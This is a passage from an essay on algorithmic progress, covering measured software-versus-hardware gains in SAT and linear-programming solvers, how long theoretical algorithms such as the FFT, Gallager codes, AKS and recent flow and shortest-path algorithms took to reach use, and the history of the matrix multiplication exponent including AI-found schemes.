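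### Progress in measured performance

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiled records of program performance in satisfiability, games, factoring, physics simulation, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much to performance gains as better hardware. For instance, the best chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and her noisy data are consistent with hardware accounting for half of that gain.

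Gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from faster hardware. In 2008 a Swedish chess rating list moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program took the lead, so the jump in ratings had two causes. The record for factoring large numbers grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, but the computation used for each record also grew about ten-thousandfold, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better methods. She also found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy in machine learning, but those findings are long out of date.

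Grace also warns that people tend to report on algorithms that improved quickly. Her satisfiability data support this. On 189 problems that competitions reused between 2007 and 2011, the fastest solver needed about 19 percent less time each year. João Marques-Silva, by contrast, picked examples to illustrate how fast solvers were advancing. One of his problems took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a roughly 180,000-fold speedup, on hardware he did not specify.

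Every known solver takes exponential time in the worst case, so even the slower of these trends would count as no improvement under Sherry and Thompson's rule.

The most direct comparison comes from Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They borrowed old computers from friends and colleagues, hunted down the code of old solvers, and ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 machine and a 2019 machine. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average they solved this many:

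| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine solved more problems than old software on the new one, 94 to 80. The two tie at 124 if one counts every problem that at least one solver in each group could handle. The choice of problems may favour the new solvers, since developers have often used this collection to tune their programs. But one of the new solvers did surprisingly badly on the old machine, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers had tuned it to modern hardware. New hardware alone added 27 problems and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138, so the gains from software and hardware cannot simply be added up.

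Fichte and colleagues also tested a set of solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, which makes the methods easier to compare. Plain backtracking makes choices one at a time and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Clause learning also works out which choices caused the contradiction and records a rule against repeating them. Backtracking solved 4 of the 200 problems on the 2019 computer, while clause learning solved 31 on the 1999 one. So without simplifying the formulas first, clause learning helped more than twenty years of hardware improvements did. When the researchers added a program that simplifies the formulas, backtracking on the 2019 computer solved 45.

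### Hanson's puzzle

The economist Robin Hanson, who quoted a draft of Grace's report on his blog Overcoming Bias, thought it odd that algorithms and hardware improve at such similar rates, because they are developed so differently. Huge companies make chips through closely coordinated investment, while many small groups develop algorithms by watching and copying each other.

Hanson considered four common causes. The first was that digital technologies improve fast in general, though many have not. The second and third were that better software tools speed up both kinds of work, and that better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible, but neither fitted what he had heard about the two fields. He preferred the fourth, that people have plenty of candidate algorithms and faster hardware lets them try more. He later added a variant in which people already know the better algorithms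 but have to wait for larger machines before the gains outweigh the extra overhead.

If Hanson's explanation is right, progress should slow for sequential algorithms but not for parallel ones, because processors had almost stopped getting faster at doing one thing at a time while parallel hardware was still improving. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had improvements in their parallel algorithms than in their sequential ones. This fits his explanation only loosely, because the trend began long before the slowdown he had in mind.

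The survey of textbook problems fits Hanson's explanation badly, because the share of families that improved fell from a third to 7 percent while hardware was getting exponentially better. Proving a better worst-case bound usually takes no computing power, so there is little reason for progress on these bounds to follow hardware. Hanson's explanation is more plausible for software like satisfiability solvers, whose developers can test ideas by running them. The similarity between algorithm and hardware rates may also be partly due to the choice of examples. Grace's come from fields where people keep records, and several became well known because their software had improved so much. Across Sherry and Thompson's 113 families, the rates run from zero to more than 1,000 percent a year and do not cluster around the hardware rate.

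Hanson concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains, since progress in software would have to wait for hardware. That would make a software intelligence explosion less likely, because the stock of chips stays roughly fixed during one. The satisfiability experiment cannot settle whether software progress depends on faster hardware. The new solvers did very well on a computer from 1999, but their developers had two decades of faster machines to use in developing them.

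## How long theoretical algorithms took to reach use

The surveys leave out whether and when people used an algorithm, but the histories of individual algorithms can show this. These algorithms range from one that people were using before its paper came out to several that have found no users.

### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes N measurements of a signal, such as the shaking of the ground in an earthquake, and calculates the strength of each frequency. The direct method takes on the order of N² operations. The statistician John Tukey noticed that when N is a product ab, the number of operations falls to N(a + b). For a signal of ordinary length, say 1,024 measurements, with a = b = 32, that is 65,536 operations instead of about a million. Splitting N repeatedly until only factors of 2 remain reduces the number to the order of N log N, or about 10,000, which is a hundredth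 of what the direct method needs.

Tukey showed the idea to Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers. Garwin wanted to use it to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, which depended on detecting explosions in long seismic records because the Soviet Union would not allow inspections. In late 1963 he asked James Cooley, a new employee at IBM, to program the method, and told him it was for a study of helium crystals. Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, admits that he did not see the point and put his own research first until Garwin's telephone calls, some to Cooley's manager, changed his mind. Garwin's contacts were asking for copies of the program before Cooley had any plan to publish. The paper appeared in April 1965, so there was effectively no lag between publication and use.

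A geophysicist in Cooley's department tried the program on 2,048 samples from an earthquake record. It gave the promised speedup, and further tests showed its results were also more accurate than those of conventional methods. Engineers at MIT had already worked out digital methods for processing speech, music and images, but the amount of computation was their main obstacle. About 100 people, including heart surgeons and oceanographers, came to a workshop on the algorithm in 1967. One participant, Janine Connes, needed transforms of 512,000 points, too many for the fast memory of any existing machine. A graduate student worked with her on a version that used auxiliary storage.

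Rockmore (1999), in *The FFT*, attributes the algorithm's rapid spread partly to timing. New converters could sample a voltage 300,000 times a second, which left scientists with far more data than they could analyse. IBM also put the algorithm in the public domain, because it doubted that it could get a patent, since Tukey was not an employee, and expected to make its money selling computers.

Carl Friedrich Gauss had already used the idea in the early nineteenth century to interpolate the orbits of asteroids, but his method appeared only in his collected works. In 1942 Danielson and Lanczos published a version for X-ray crystallography that took 140 minutes to compute 64 coefficients. The lag is therefore about 160 years if one credits Gauss with the algorithm, 23 years if one credits Danielson and Lanczos, and zero if one credits Cooley and Tukey.

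### Linear programming

Linear programming means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest blend of fuels, when the cost and all the restrictions are linear formulas. The possible plans form a solid with flat faces, and one of its corners is optimal. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which the method visits all 2ⁿ corners, about 10¹⁵ for 50 variables. On companies' real problems, however, the number of steps was usually a small multiple of the number of restrictions.

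Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method, a different approach, solves every linear program in polynomial time. The method encloses the possible plans in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and checks its centre. If the centre breaks a restriction, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. With n variables, each such step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by about e^(−1/(2n)).

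For 1,000 variables, each step of the basic ellipsoid method removes only about one part in 2,000 of the ellipsoid's volume. Halving the ellipsoid's width in every direction shrinks its volume by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes about 1.4 million steps of roughly a million multiplications each. The basic method shrinks the ellipsoid at nearly the same rate on easy problems as on hard ones, so it lacks the speed on typical inputs that made simplex useful. Theorists have used the ellipsoid method extensively in proofs, but it did not become a general-purpose solver.

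In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs found a polynomial method that was also fast. It moves through the inside of the solid instead of along its edges. Later versions typically need a few dozen steps even on large problems, though each step takes a lot of computation. AT&T patented the method and by about 1989 was selling it with a computer for $8.9 million. By then, other researchers had shown that it was closely related to "barrier" methods from the 1960s, so programmers could build on techniques they already knew. These methods, called interior-point methods, were a standard part of commercial solvers within about a decade.

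The 2010 report by the US president's science advisers relied on an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better software for about 43,000. This model was exceptional. Robert Bixby, a founder of the company behind the solver CPLEX, compared old and new methods on a wider set of problems and found that between 1988 and 2004, algorithms became about 3,300 times faster and machines about 1,600 times faster.

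Only part of the factor of 3,300 comes from theory, in the sense of a better growth rate. Interior-point methods have a better growth rate, and they are the fastest choice on many large models. But the factor also includes gains from better versions of simplex, preprocessing that removes redundant restrictions, and code that efficiently handles matrices that are mostly zeros, none of which improved the worst-case bound. Competition from Karmarkar's method probably encouraged some of the work on simplex, so theory's share is even harder to separate out. The software gains later slowed. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found a ninefold gain from software and a twentyfold gain from hardware.

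### Codes and network equations

Gallager's error-correcting codes took much longer to reach use. In such codes, a transmitter adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In his 1960 doctoral thesis, Gallager proposed codes in which each check involves only a few bits. The decoder passes estimates back and forth between the bits and the checks until the estimates agree. The work in each round of this exchange grows only in proportion to the length of the coded block.

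That was still too much for the machines of the time. The satellite television standard DVB-S2, which adopted such codes in 2005, uses blocks of up to 64,800 bits. If each bit is in about three checks, and the decoder sends messages in both directions for 50 rounds, decoding a block takes about 20 million messages. A computer of the early 1960s, at around 100,000 operations a second, would have needed more than three minutes to decode a block that a television receiver has to decode in about a millisecond.

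Most researchers had also forgotten the codes, so slow hardware explains only part of the delay. In 1993 French engineers introduced turbo codes, which use a similar back-and-forth decoder and came surprisingly close to the theoretical limit on reliable communication. David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes soon afterwards. Only about ten of the 45 years the codes took to reach a satellite standard came after that rediscovery. The standard, DVB-S2, carries roughly 30 percent more data than its predecessor in the same conditions, though part of that gain comes from better modulation.

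Solvers for Laplacian systems have succeeded more slowly and less completely. A Laplacian system can describe, for example, a network of resistors where we know the currents flowing in and out and want to find the voltages. In 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that such systems can be solved in nearly linear time, meaning the number of connections times some power of log n, where n is the number of junctions. The power in their first version was high. For a million junctions log n is about 20, so each extra power multiplies the bound by about 20.

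Others reduced the power over the next decade. In 2016 Rasmus Kyng and Sushant Sachdeva found a much simpler algorithm, which eliminates one variable at a time, as in school algebra, but keeps only a random sample of the new terms this creates. Kyng, Spielman and Yuan Gao turned it into a solver in 2023 that competed well with established programs. By then nearly twenty years had passed, and the solver was still research software. Engineers needed it less because multigrid and incomplete factorisation, methods from the 1960s and 1970s, already handled many of their systems well.

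### A primality test without users

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena settled an old question by finding a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime. The AKS test is always right, uses no randomness and depends on no unproved conjecture. Developers of encryption software did not adopt it quickly, even though their programs constantly need large primes.

But that software already had the Miller–Rabin test from the 1970s. Each round uses a random number, and a composite number passes with probability at most one in four. After 64 independent rounds, the chance of a mistake is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, well below the chance that the computer malfunctions. With schoolbook multiplication, one round takes on the order of b³ steps for a number of b bits. The fastest version of AKS with a proven running time takes about b⁶. At 1,024 bits, leaving out constant factors, AKS therefore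 needs around 17 million times as many steps as all 64 rounds.

AKS also has a worse growth rate than its rival, so it doesn't become the faster test however large the number. It does give a certain answer, but people who want certainty, mostly those hunting for record primes, have had tests based on elliptic curves since the 1980s. These tests are much faster in practice and also produce a proof that others can check quickly, although nobody has proved that they always finish in polynomial time.

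### Almost-linear flow

The minimum-cost flow problem is to find the cheapest way to send goods through a network whose connections have limited capacities. By the end of the 1990s, the best bounds on running time for a network with m connections grew roughly as m^(3/2), even for the simpler problem of finding the most that can get through. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022), by Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and four other theorists, lowered the bound for both problems to m^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that tends to 0 as m grows.

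The o(1) term in the exponent of the almost-linear bound, m^(1+o(1)), tends to 0 very slowly. Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues simplify the algorithm in *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (2026) and write out the factor that multiplies m, the number of connections in the network. The factor is e raised to a constant times (log m)^(20/21) · log log m. If the constant is 1, then for any network with more than 17 connections, the factor is larger than m, and the bound is therefore above m², until m has about 10⁴¹ digits. The running time could be much lower than the bound, but the theorem is no reason to expect a fast program.

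Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues described the first implementation in September 2026, in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*. They considered a faithful version hopeless and kept only the core of the method, which starts with a flow that meets all demands and repeatedly pushes goods around loops in the network that lower the cost without coming too close to the capacity limits. To find these loops, the theoretical algorithm maintains a complex collection of spanning trees (sets of connections that link all junctions without forming a loop). The program instead uses a single tree of shortest paths, which it repairs as it runs. It also estimates the benefit of each push more accurately, which allows much larger steps, and moves goods in fixed units so that rounding errors cannot create or destroy any.

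Schätzle and colleagues compared this program with two highly tuned solvers from LEMON, a free library, on 12 families of test networks. They focused on how fast running time grew, because their code was not yet optimised. The new program's running time grew at a competitive rate on five families and more slowly than LEMON's on two. On the best family, a type of wide grid, it grew as the number of connections to the power 1.04, compared with 1.48 for LEMON. At those rates, if the new program's constant factor were 100 times as large as LEMON's, it would become faster at about 35,000 connections, and it did overtake one of LEMON's solvers on large grids. It scaled worse than LEMON on two families, and on two others it eventually failed to find the best flow.

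This is encouraging for a first attempt, but the test favoured the program. Each network had a single timed run, and the timings assume that the user already knows the right unit for the goods. The program also has no proof of almost-linear time, so its results support the general approach more than the theorem. The results also led to some new theory, because the programmers noticed that ordinary shortest-path trees worked about as well as the elaborate ones and told other researchers, who proved a version of this for slightly randomised inputs.

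### Shortest paths

Dijkstra's method visits the junctions of a network in order of their distance from the start. This amounts to sorting them, which takes on the order of n log n steps for n junctions. In April 2025 Ran Duan and four colleagues published an algorithm that doesn't fully sort the junctions. It works outward in batches and looks for pivots, which are junctions that lie on the shortest routes to many others. It can then continue from a few pivots instead of from every junction at the edge of the explored area. According to Quanta Magazine, the last piece they needed was a technique Duan had devised in 2018 for another network problem.

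Code followed quickly. A programmer, Rohan Paranjpe, had published a prototype by August 2025, and Castro and colleagues published a careful C++ version in November. On the full US road network, with 23 million junctions, their program took 19 seconds, while Dijkstra's method took 4. On their largest random networks it also used almost three times as much memory as Dijkstra's method. Poor programming is an unlikely explanation, since they had already replaced the textbook routine for finding the k-th smallest item with one about ten times as fast. Following the theory more closely made the program even slower. The proof requires converting the network first so that no junction has more than two outgoing roads, and including this step increased the time on a random network of 8 million junctions from 15 seconds to 183. Writing the program also exposed an error in the published argument, and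 Duan and his colleagues confirmed both the error and the proposed repair.

Valko, Paranjpe and Marx Gómez (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network*, tested BMSSP on a network that routes Bitcoin payments. They used five snapshots of the network, the largest with about 15,600 nodes, and 100 starting points in each. At best, BMSSP took nearly twice as long as Dijkstra's algorithm. They expect better implementations, and point out that Dijkstra's algorithm took on the order of n² steps for n nodes until Donald Johnson gave it a better queue in 1977.

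That precedent is weaker than it looks because the possible gain is much smaller this time. Johnson's queue removed almost a factor of n on sparse networks, while the new algorithm could remove only the cube root of log n, which is about 2.9 for the US road network. Castro and colleagues estimate that the new algorithm's constant factor on that network is about ten times Dijkstra's.

One test, on networks of up to 100,000 junctions, did find the new algorithm faster than Dijkstra's method on several dense types (Gromov and Nesterov, 2026, *On the Efficiency of Bounded Multi-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*). But the test used an ordinary hash table in place of the new algorithm's special data structure, and it ran Dijkstra's method with a binary heap, a queue that suits sparse networks. The result may reflect that choice of queue, because on a dense network Dijkstra's method with a plain list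 finishes in about the time it takes to read all the connections, and the new algorithm has no theoretical advantage there.

Theorists have since improved the bound further, but in ways even more remote from practice. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) replaces the factor (log n)^(2/3) with √(log n · log log n) on sparse networks. Ignoring constant factors, the new expression is larger at 33 million junctions (10.8, compared with 8.5 for the old one) and becomes smaller only above about 10²⁹⁶ junctions.

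*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, November 2026) presented an algorithm that takes m + n log log log n expected steps on networks with two-way connections. Its main construction assumes that the number of vertices N is larger than about (log N)⁶⁴, which first happens near 10¹⁷⁷. The algorithm treats every smaller network as a special case and searches it directly. The growth rate is remarkable, but the algorithm as written would not use its main construction on any network that could exist.

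### What the cases have in common

| Algorithm | Published | First serious use | Lag | Gain in use or in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Fourier transform | 1965 | By 1965 | None | About 100 times fewer operations for 1,000 points |
| Ellipsoid method | 1979 | None as a general solver | – | Slower than simplex |
| Interior-point linear programming | 1984 | About 1989 | 5 years | Part of a 3,300-fold software gain |
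| Gallager's codes | 1960 | 2005 | 45 years | Part of a 30% gain in satellite capacity |
| Laplacian solvers | 2004 | Research software by 2023 | About 20 years, still not routine | Competitive with older solvers |
| AKS primality test | 2002 | None | – | Slower than its rivals |
| Almost-linear flow | 2022 | None; first program in 2026 | 4 years so far | Slower growth on 2 of 12 families |
| Duan's shortest paths | 2025 | None; first program after 4 months | Over a year so far | About 2 to 5 times slower in most tests |

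For the algorithms that reached routine use, the lag ranged from zero to 45 years. An average would mean little, because five of the eight algorithms are not in routine use, and the recent ones have had little time to get there.

The fast Fourier transform had a short program, needed no extra storage for the data, had a small constant factor, and removed nearly a whole factor of N from the running time. People also already had data they could not process without it. Interior-point methods had a more complicated program and took years of engineering, but oil companies and airlines already used linear programming and had good reason to pay for that work. By contrast, the existing alternatives to AKS and the new shortest-path algorithm were simple and already fast enough.

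The effect of having a waiting user is hard to separate from the effect of a large gain, because people ask for an algorithm when they expect it to save them a lot. The eight cases also cannot show how often theory reaches practice, because they were chosen for being well known. The fast Fourier transform is well known because it succeeded and AKS because it answered a famous question, but most theoretical algorithms did neither. In the comments under Lipton's *Galactic Algorithms*, a reader asked what share of papers at the main theory conferences describe galactic algorithms. Another reader answered 95 percent for STOC and FOCS, the two broadest conferences, and 75 percent for SODA, which specialises in algorithms. These were guesses without data, but a representative sample would surely contain many more unused algorithms than the table does.

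### What AI programmers could shorten

AI systems can most obviously save time on writing and tuning programs. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a programmer who spent three days rewriting a simulation of chemical reactions in a faster language and made it about a hundred times as fast. An AI agent could do such work routinely, and for many more algorithms than people have time to try. Schätzle and colleagues already used AI agents for parts of their flow program. AI also generated the proof of one of the program's estimates, and two of the colleagues checked that proof.

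Programming was not the main cause of the longest lags, though. Cooley wrote his program within months, with interruptions, and the new shortest-path algorithm had a prototype after four months. Writing either program in a day would have changed little, and for the shortest-path algorithm it would only have shown sooner that the algorithm was slower. Faster programming matters most where an algorithm is promising but laborious to implement, as interior-point methods were in the 1980s and flow algorithms may be now.

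AI could also shorten the time that useful algorithms go unnoticed. Gallager's codes were mostly forgotten for about thirty years, and the fast Fourier transform was rediscovered several times. A system that reads the whole literature and compares old methods with current hardware might have noticed the codes well before 1995. It could not have made them practical in 1960, because the decoder needed fast, cheap chips that did not yet exist. Standards committees and equipment makers then took several more years, and better software would have saved only some of that time.

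Tuning can reduce a large constant factor that comes from inefficient code, perhaps by ten or a hundred times, but removing a factor that the proof depends on, such as the one in the almost-linear flow bound, takes a new algorithm. Kyng and Sachdeva found one for Laplacian systems twelve years after the first theorem. AI systems that prove theorems might find such simplifications much sooner, but one may not always exist. Even a perfect implementation of the AKS primality test would be slower than Miller–Rabin unless somebody also lowered the exponent in its running time.

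The flow program suggests a third possibility, that programmers can keep the idea and give up the guarantee. Schätzle and colleagues tried several kinds of trees, stopping rules and ways of handling precision before settling on a version, and they still do not know why it does so well on wide grids and badly elsewhere. AI agents could try thousands of such variants, but each one must be timed on large inputs, and in one of the larger tests a LEMON solver was still running after 48 hours.

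## Matrix multiplication, from Strassen to the exact exponent

Matrix multiplication is the best test of how much a better growth rate would help AI. AI systems spend most of their computation on it, so even a speedup of a few percent would be valuable.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Take two 2 × 2 matrices, the first with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the second with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The textbook method combines each row of the first with each column of the second. The four entries of the product are ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which takes eight multiplications and four additions. Volker Strassen found seven products that are enough:

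p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
p₂ = (c + d)e
p₃ = a(f − h)
p₄ = d(g − e)
p₅ = (a + b)h
p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅, and the bottom row is p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. The second entry is easy to check: a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. In 1971 Shmuel Winograd proved that no method can use only six multiplications.

For single numbers, this method isn't worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication and adds fourteen additions and subtractions. But every product takes its left factor from the first matrix and its right factor from the second. As *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* explains, the letters can therefore stand for whole matrices, even though the order of multiplication matters for matrices. Two large matrices can be cut into quarters and multiplied using seven products of quarters.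 Each of those seven products can be computed the same way, and so on with smaller and smaller matrices.

Doubling n therefore requires seven times as many multiplications, instead of eight. Ten halvings reduce a matrix with 1,024 rows to single numbers, so the count is 7¹⁰, or 282 million, compared with 1.07 billion for the textbook method. In general, the count is n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. This recursion is why theorists care so much about tiny matrices. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who has held several of the records for the exponent, told Quanta Magazine (*New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*, 2024) that nobody can look at a matrix with 100 rows and think of the best algorithm, but that a good scheme for small matrices also gives one for large matrices.

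### Strassen's method on real chips

The textbook method takes 2n³ − n² operations to multiply two n × n matrices, counting additions and multiplications equally. One level of Strassen's method uses seven multiplications and 18 additions of half-size blocks, for a total of 1.75n³ + 2.75n² operations. This is fewer than the textbook method when n is above 15. The saving grows with n, reaching 12.3 percent at n = 1,000, but never exceeds 12.5 percent because one level only replaces eight block multiplications with seven.

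Measured crossover sizes are much larger, mostly from several hundred to a few thousand rows on ordinary processors, depending on the machine and on how good the competing code is. Jianyu Huang, Chenhan Yu and Robert van de Geijn wrote a careful version of Strassen's algorithm for NVIDIA's V100, a graphics chip from 2017, and compared it with NVIDIA's own library. One level of recursion was faster from 1,536 rows, about a hundred times the size the operation count suggests, and ran at most 1.11 times as fast (the theoretical limit is 8/7, or about 1.14). Two levels ran up to 1.19 times as fast, but only from 7,680 rows and with extra memory.

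The main reason is memory traffic. When a chip multiplies two large blocks, it fetches each number once and uses it many times. When it adds two blocks, it fetches two numbers and writes one back for every operation. Newer chips make this imbalance worse. NVIDIA's H100 has tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small blocks of matrices. They can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but the chip's main memory can deliver only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second.

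For matrices with 8,192 rows, the textbook method takes at least 1.1 milliseconds on such a chip, so one level of Strassen's method can save at most 0.14 milliseconds. If the program does the 18 block additions separately, they move 1.8 gigabytes of data and take 0.54 milliseconds, four times the time saved. On these figures, Strassen's method becomes faster only above a crossover size of around 32,000 rows. Programmers can lower the crossover by adding blocks while loading them for a multiplication, as Huang and his colleagues did, but the chip still needs circuits next to its tensor cores that can do the additions fast enough.

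Rounding is the other reason. Suppose a computer keeps eight digits and has to find af + bh, where a = 1, b = 0, f = 0.3 and h = 100,000,000. The textbook method gives 0.3. Strassen's method first computes f − h, which rounds to −100,000,000, and then adds (a + b)h, which is 100,000,000, so the result is 0. In most applications such extreme cases are rare and the loss of accuracy is tolerable, but the loss grows with each further level of recursion. The 16-bit formats common in AI keep only about three digits. In 8-bit formats, even the sum of two entries may have to be rounded.

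Programs for exact algebra, which do not round numbers, switch to Strassen's method for large matrices, and IBM has long offered a version in its numerical library as an alternative to the standard routine. The method is therefore not "galactic", meaning faster only on inputs too large to arise in practice, although Lipton thought it was in 2010. Where it helps, it makes multiplication around 10 percent faster, but the chips that run AI are among the least suited to it.

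### Small schemes found by AI

A better scheme for multiplying tiny matrices can reduce the work of multiplying large ones, so it makes sense to have computers search for such schemes. In 2022 Google DeepMind turned the search into a game for AlphaTensor, a system developed from its chess and Go programs. The game starts with a three-dimensional table that records which products of the input matrices' entries add up to each entry of the answer. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce the whole table to zeros in as few moves as possible.

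AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for two levels of Strassen's method. The scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor reduced the count for some rectangular shapes, for example from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one.

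In May 2025 AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that writes and repeatedly improves programs, found a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon gave a version that does not need complex numbers. This was the first improvement on Strassen for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers that also works on blocks. It lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. Each application saves one multiplication in 49, so halving Strassen's total would require applying the scheme recursively 34 times, to a matrix with about 10²⁰ rows.

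The 3 × 3 case shows how little improvement is still possible at the smallest sizes. Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 multiplications in 1976, and nobody has found one with fewer. A 3 × 3 scheme would need 21 or fewer to have a better exponent than Strassen's, since 22 would give 2.814. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a proof from October 2026 that at least 21 are necessary, and another proof that 23 is the minimum modulo 2. So for general numbers, only a 3 × 3 scheme with exactly 21 multiplications could improve on Strassen's exponent, and no 3 × 3 scheme can do so modulo 2.

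DeepMind also rewarded AlphaTensor for shorter measured running time instead of fewer multiplications. It reported that the resulting schemes multiplied matrices with thousands of rows 10 to 20 percent faster than the usual routines on a V100 and on one of Google's own AI chips. A good implementation of Strassen's method achieves about the same gain. No widely used library seems to have made any of these schemes its default. AlphaEvolve's more useful contribution was to tune the code for the standard method, which leaves the number of multiplications unchanged.

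### The exponent from 1969 to 2026

Other theorists gave up on exact schemes for tiny matrices and looked for savings that appear only when many products are computed together. The table shows the main resulting upper bounds on ω. The last column gives the saving over the row above for matrices with 10,000 rows, on the generous assumption that the constant factors are equal.

| Year | Found by | Upper bound on ω | Saving at n = 10,000 |
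|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.780 | 1.3-fold |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 11-fold |
| 1987 | Strassen | 2.479 | 1.5-fold |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 4 percent |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 0.15 percent |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 2.8-fold |
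| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 8 percent |

Most of the later bounds depend on a trick that Dario Bini and his colleagues introduced, which is to compute an answer with an error that one can make as small as one likes. Suppose the task is to find the q sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀, for i from 1 to q. Done directly, it takes 2q multiplications. But for a small number λ,

((x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) − x₀y₀) / λ = x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ + λxᵢyᵢ.

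The last term is the error, and it shrinks with λ. All the sums share the product x₀y₀, so q + 1 multiplications are enough. Bini also showed how to remove the error by combining the results for several values of λ. This increases the constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

Strassen used these sums for his 1987 bound. They closely resemble the product of a 1 × 2 matrix and a 2 × q matrix, which also consists of q sums of two terms, but the factors in the second term are swapped, so the one that varies with i comes from the first matrix instead of the second. Without this swap, one could multiply such matrices with q + 1 multiplications instead of 2q, and ω would be below 2.322. Because of this swap, Coppersmith and Winograd called the index i "schizophrenic", according to *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026).

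Strassen got round the problem by discarding part of the structure until only matrix products were left. He called this the laser method, and discarding that structure is why he reached 2.479 rather than 2.322. Coppersmith and Winograd applied an improved version to a larger set of formulas, and for more than three decades every new record came from analysing those same formulas in finer detail. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad class of such analyses could never get below 2.3078. Dupont and colleagues later used AlphaEvolve to set their record, and *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the exponent by another 0.000018 in October, to 2.37115924. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is a saving of less than 0.02 percent.

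OpenAI's September preprint ended this line of work with a new lemma that, in Li's formulation, lets one treat the mismatched terms as if they matched. The lemma holds only in the limit, when one takes many copies of the sums together, but the exponent depends only on that limit. Li shows that applying the lemma once to Strassen's 1987 sums, with q = 3, gives an exponent of 2.322, which would have beaten every record set by people. The ingredients for that step had been in print for almost forty years.

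For the October theorem, OpenAI's system replaced the older formulas with polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a polynomial with p coefficients by one with q coefficients takes only p + q − 1 multiplications instead of pq. Toom–Cook methods for multiplying large integers use the same saving. The theorem covers complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) soon extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Maier reports that the mathematicians Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that arguments of this kind cannot bring the exponent below 9/4.

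That left open whether some other argument could. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express great confidence that ω was 2, and he had expected a proof of anything higher to be nearly as hard as P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. The November theorem proved that ω is higher, at 9/4. In Maier's outline, the proof works by contradiction. A method with a lower exponent would let us repeatedly compress certain networks of small components. These networks test whether the words in a list are all different, and a separate theorem gives their minimum size. Enough rounds of compression would take them below that minimum, so no such method exists. OpenAI had the exponent checked by computer in the proof language Lean, for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. The bound of n^(9/4)/2 for each particular n comes from the written proof.

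The exponent fell by 0.004 in the 36 years after 1990 and by 0.12 in the autumn of 2026, and it will not fall again. That settles the theoretical question, but a programmer still needs to know how large a matrix must be before any of these improvements helps.

### How large an explicit algorithm has to be

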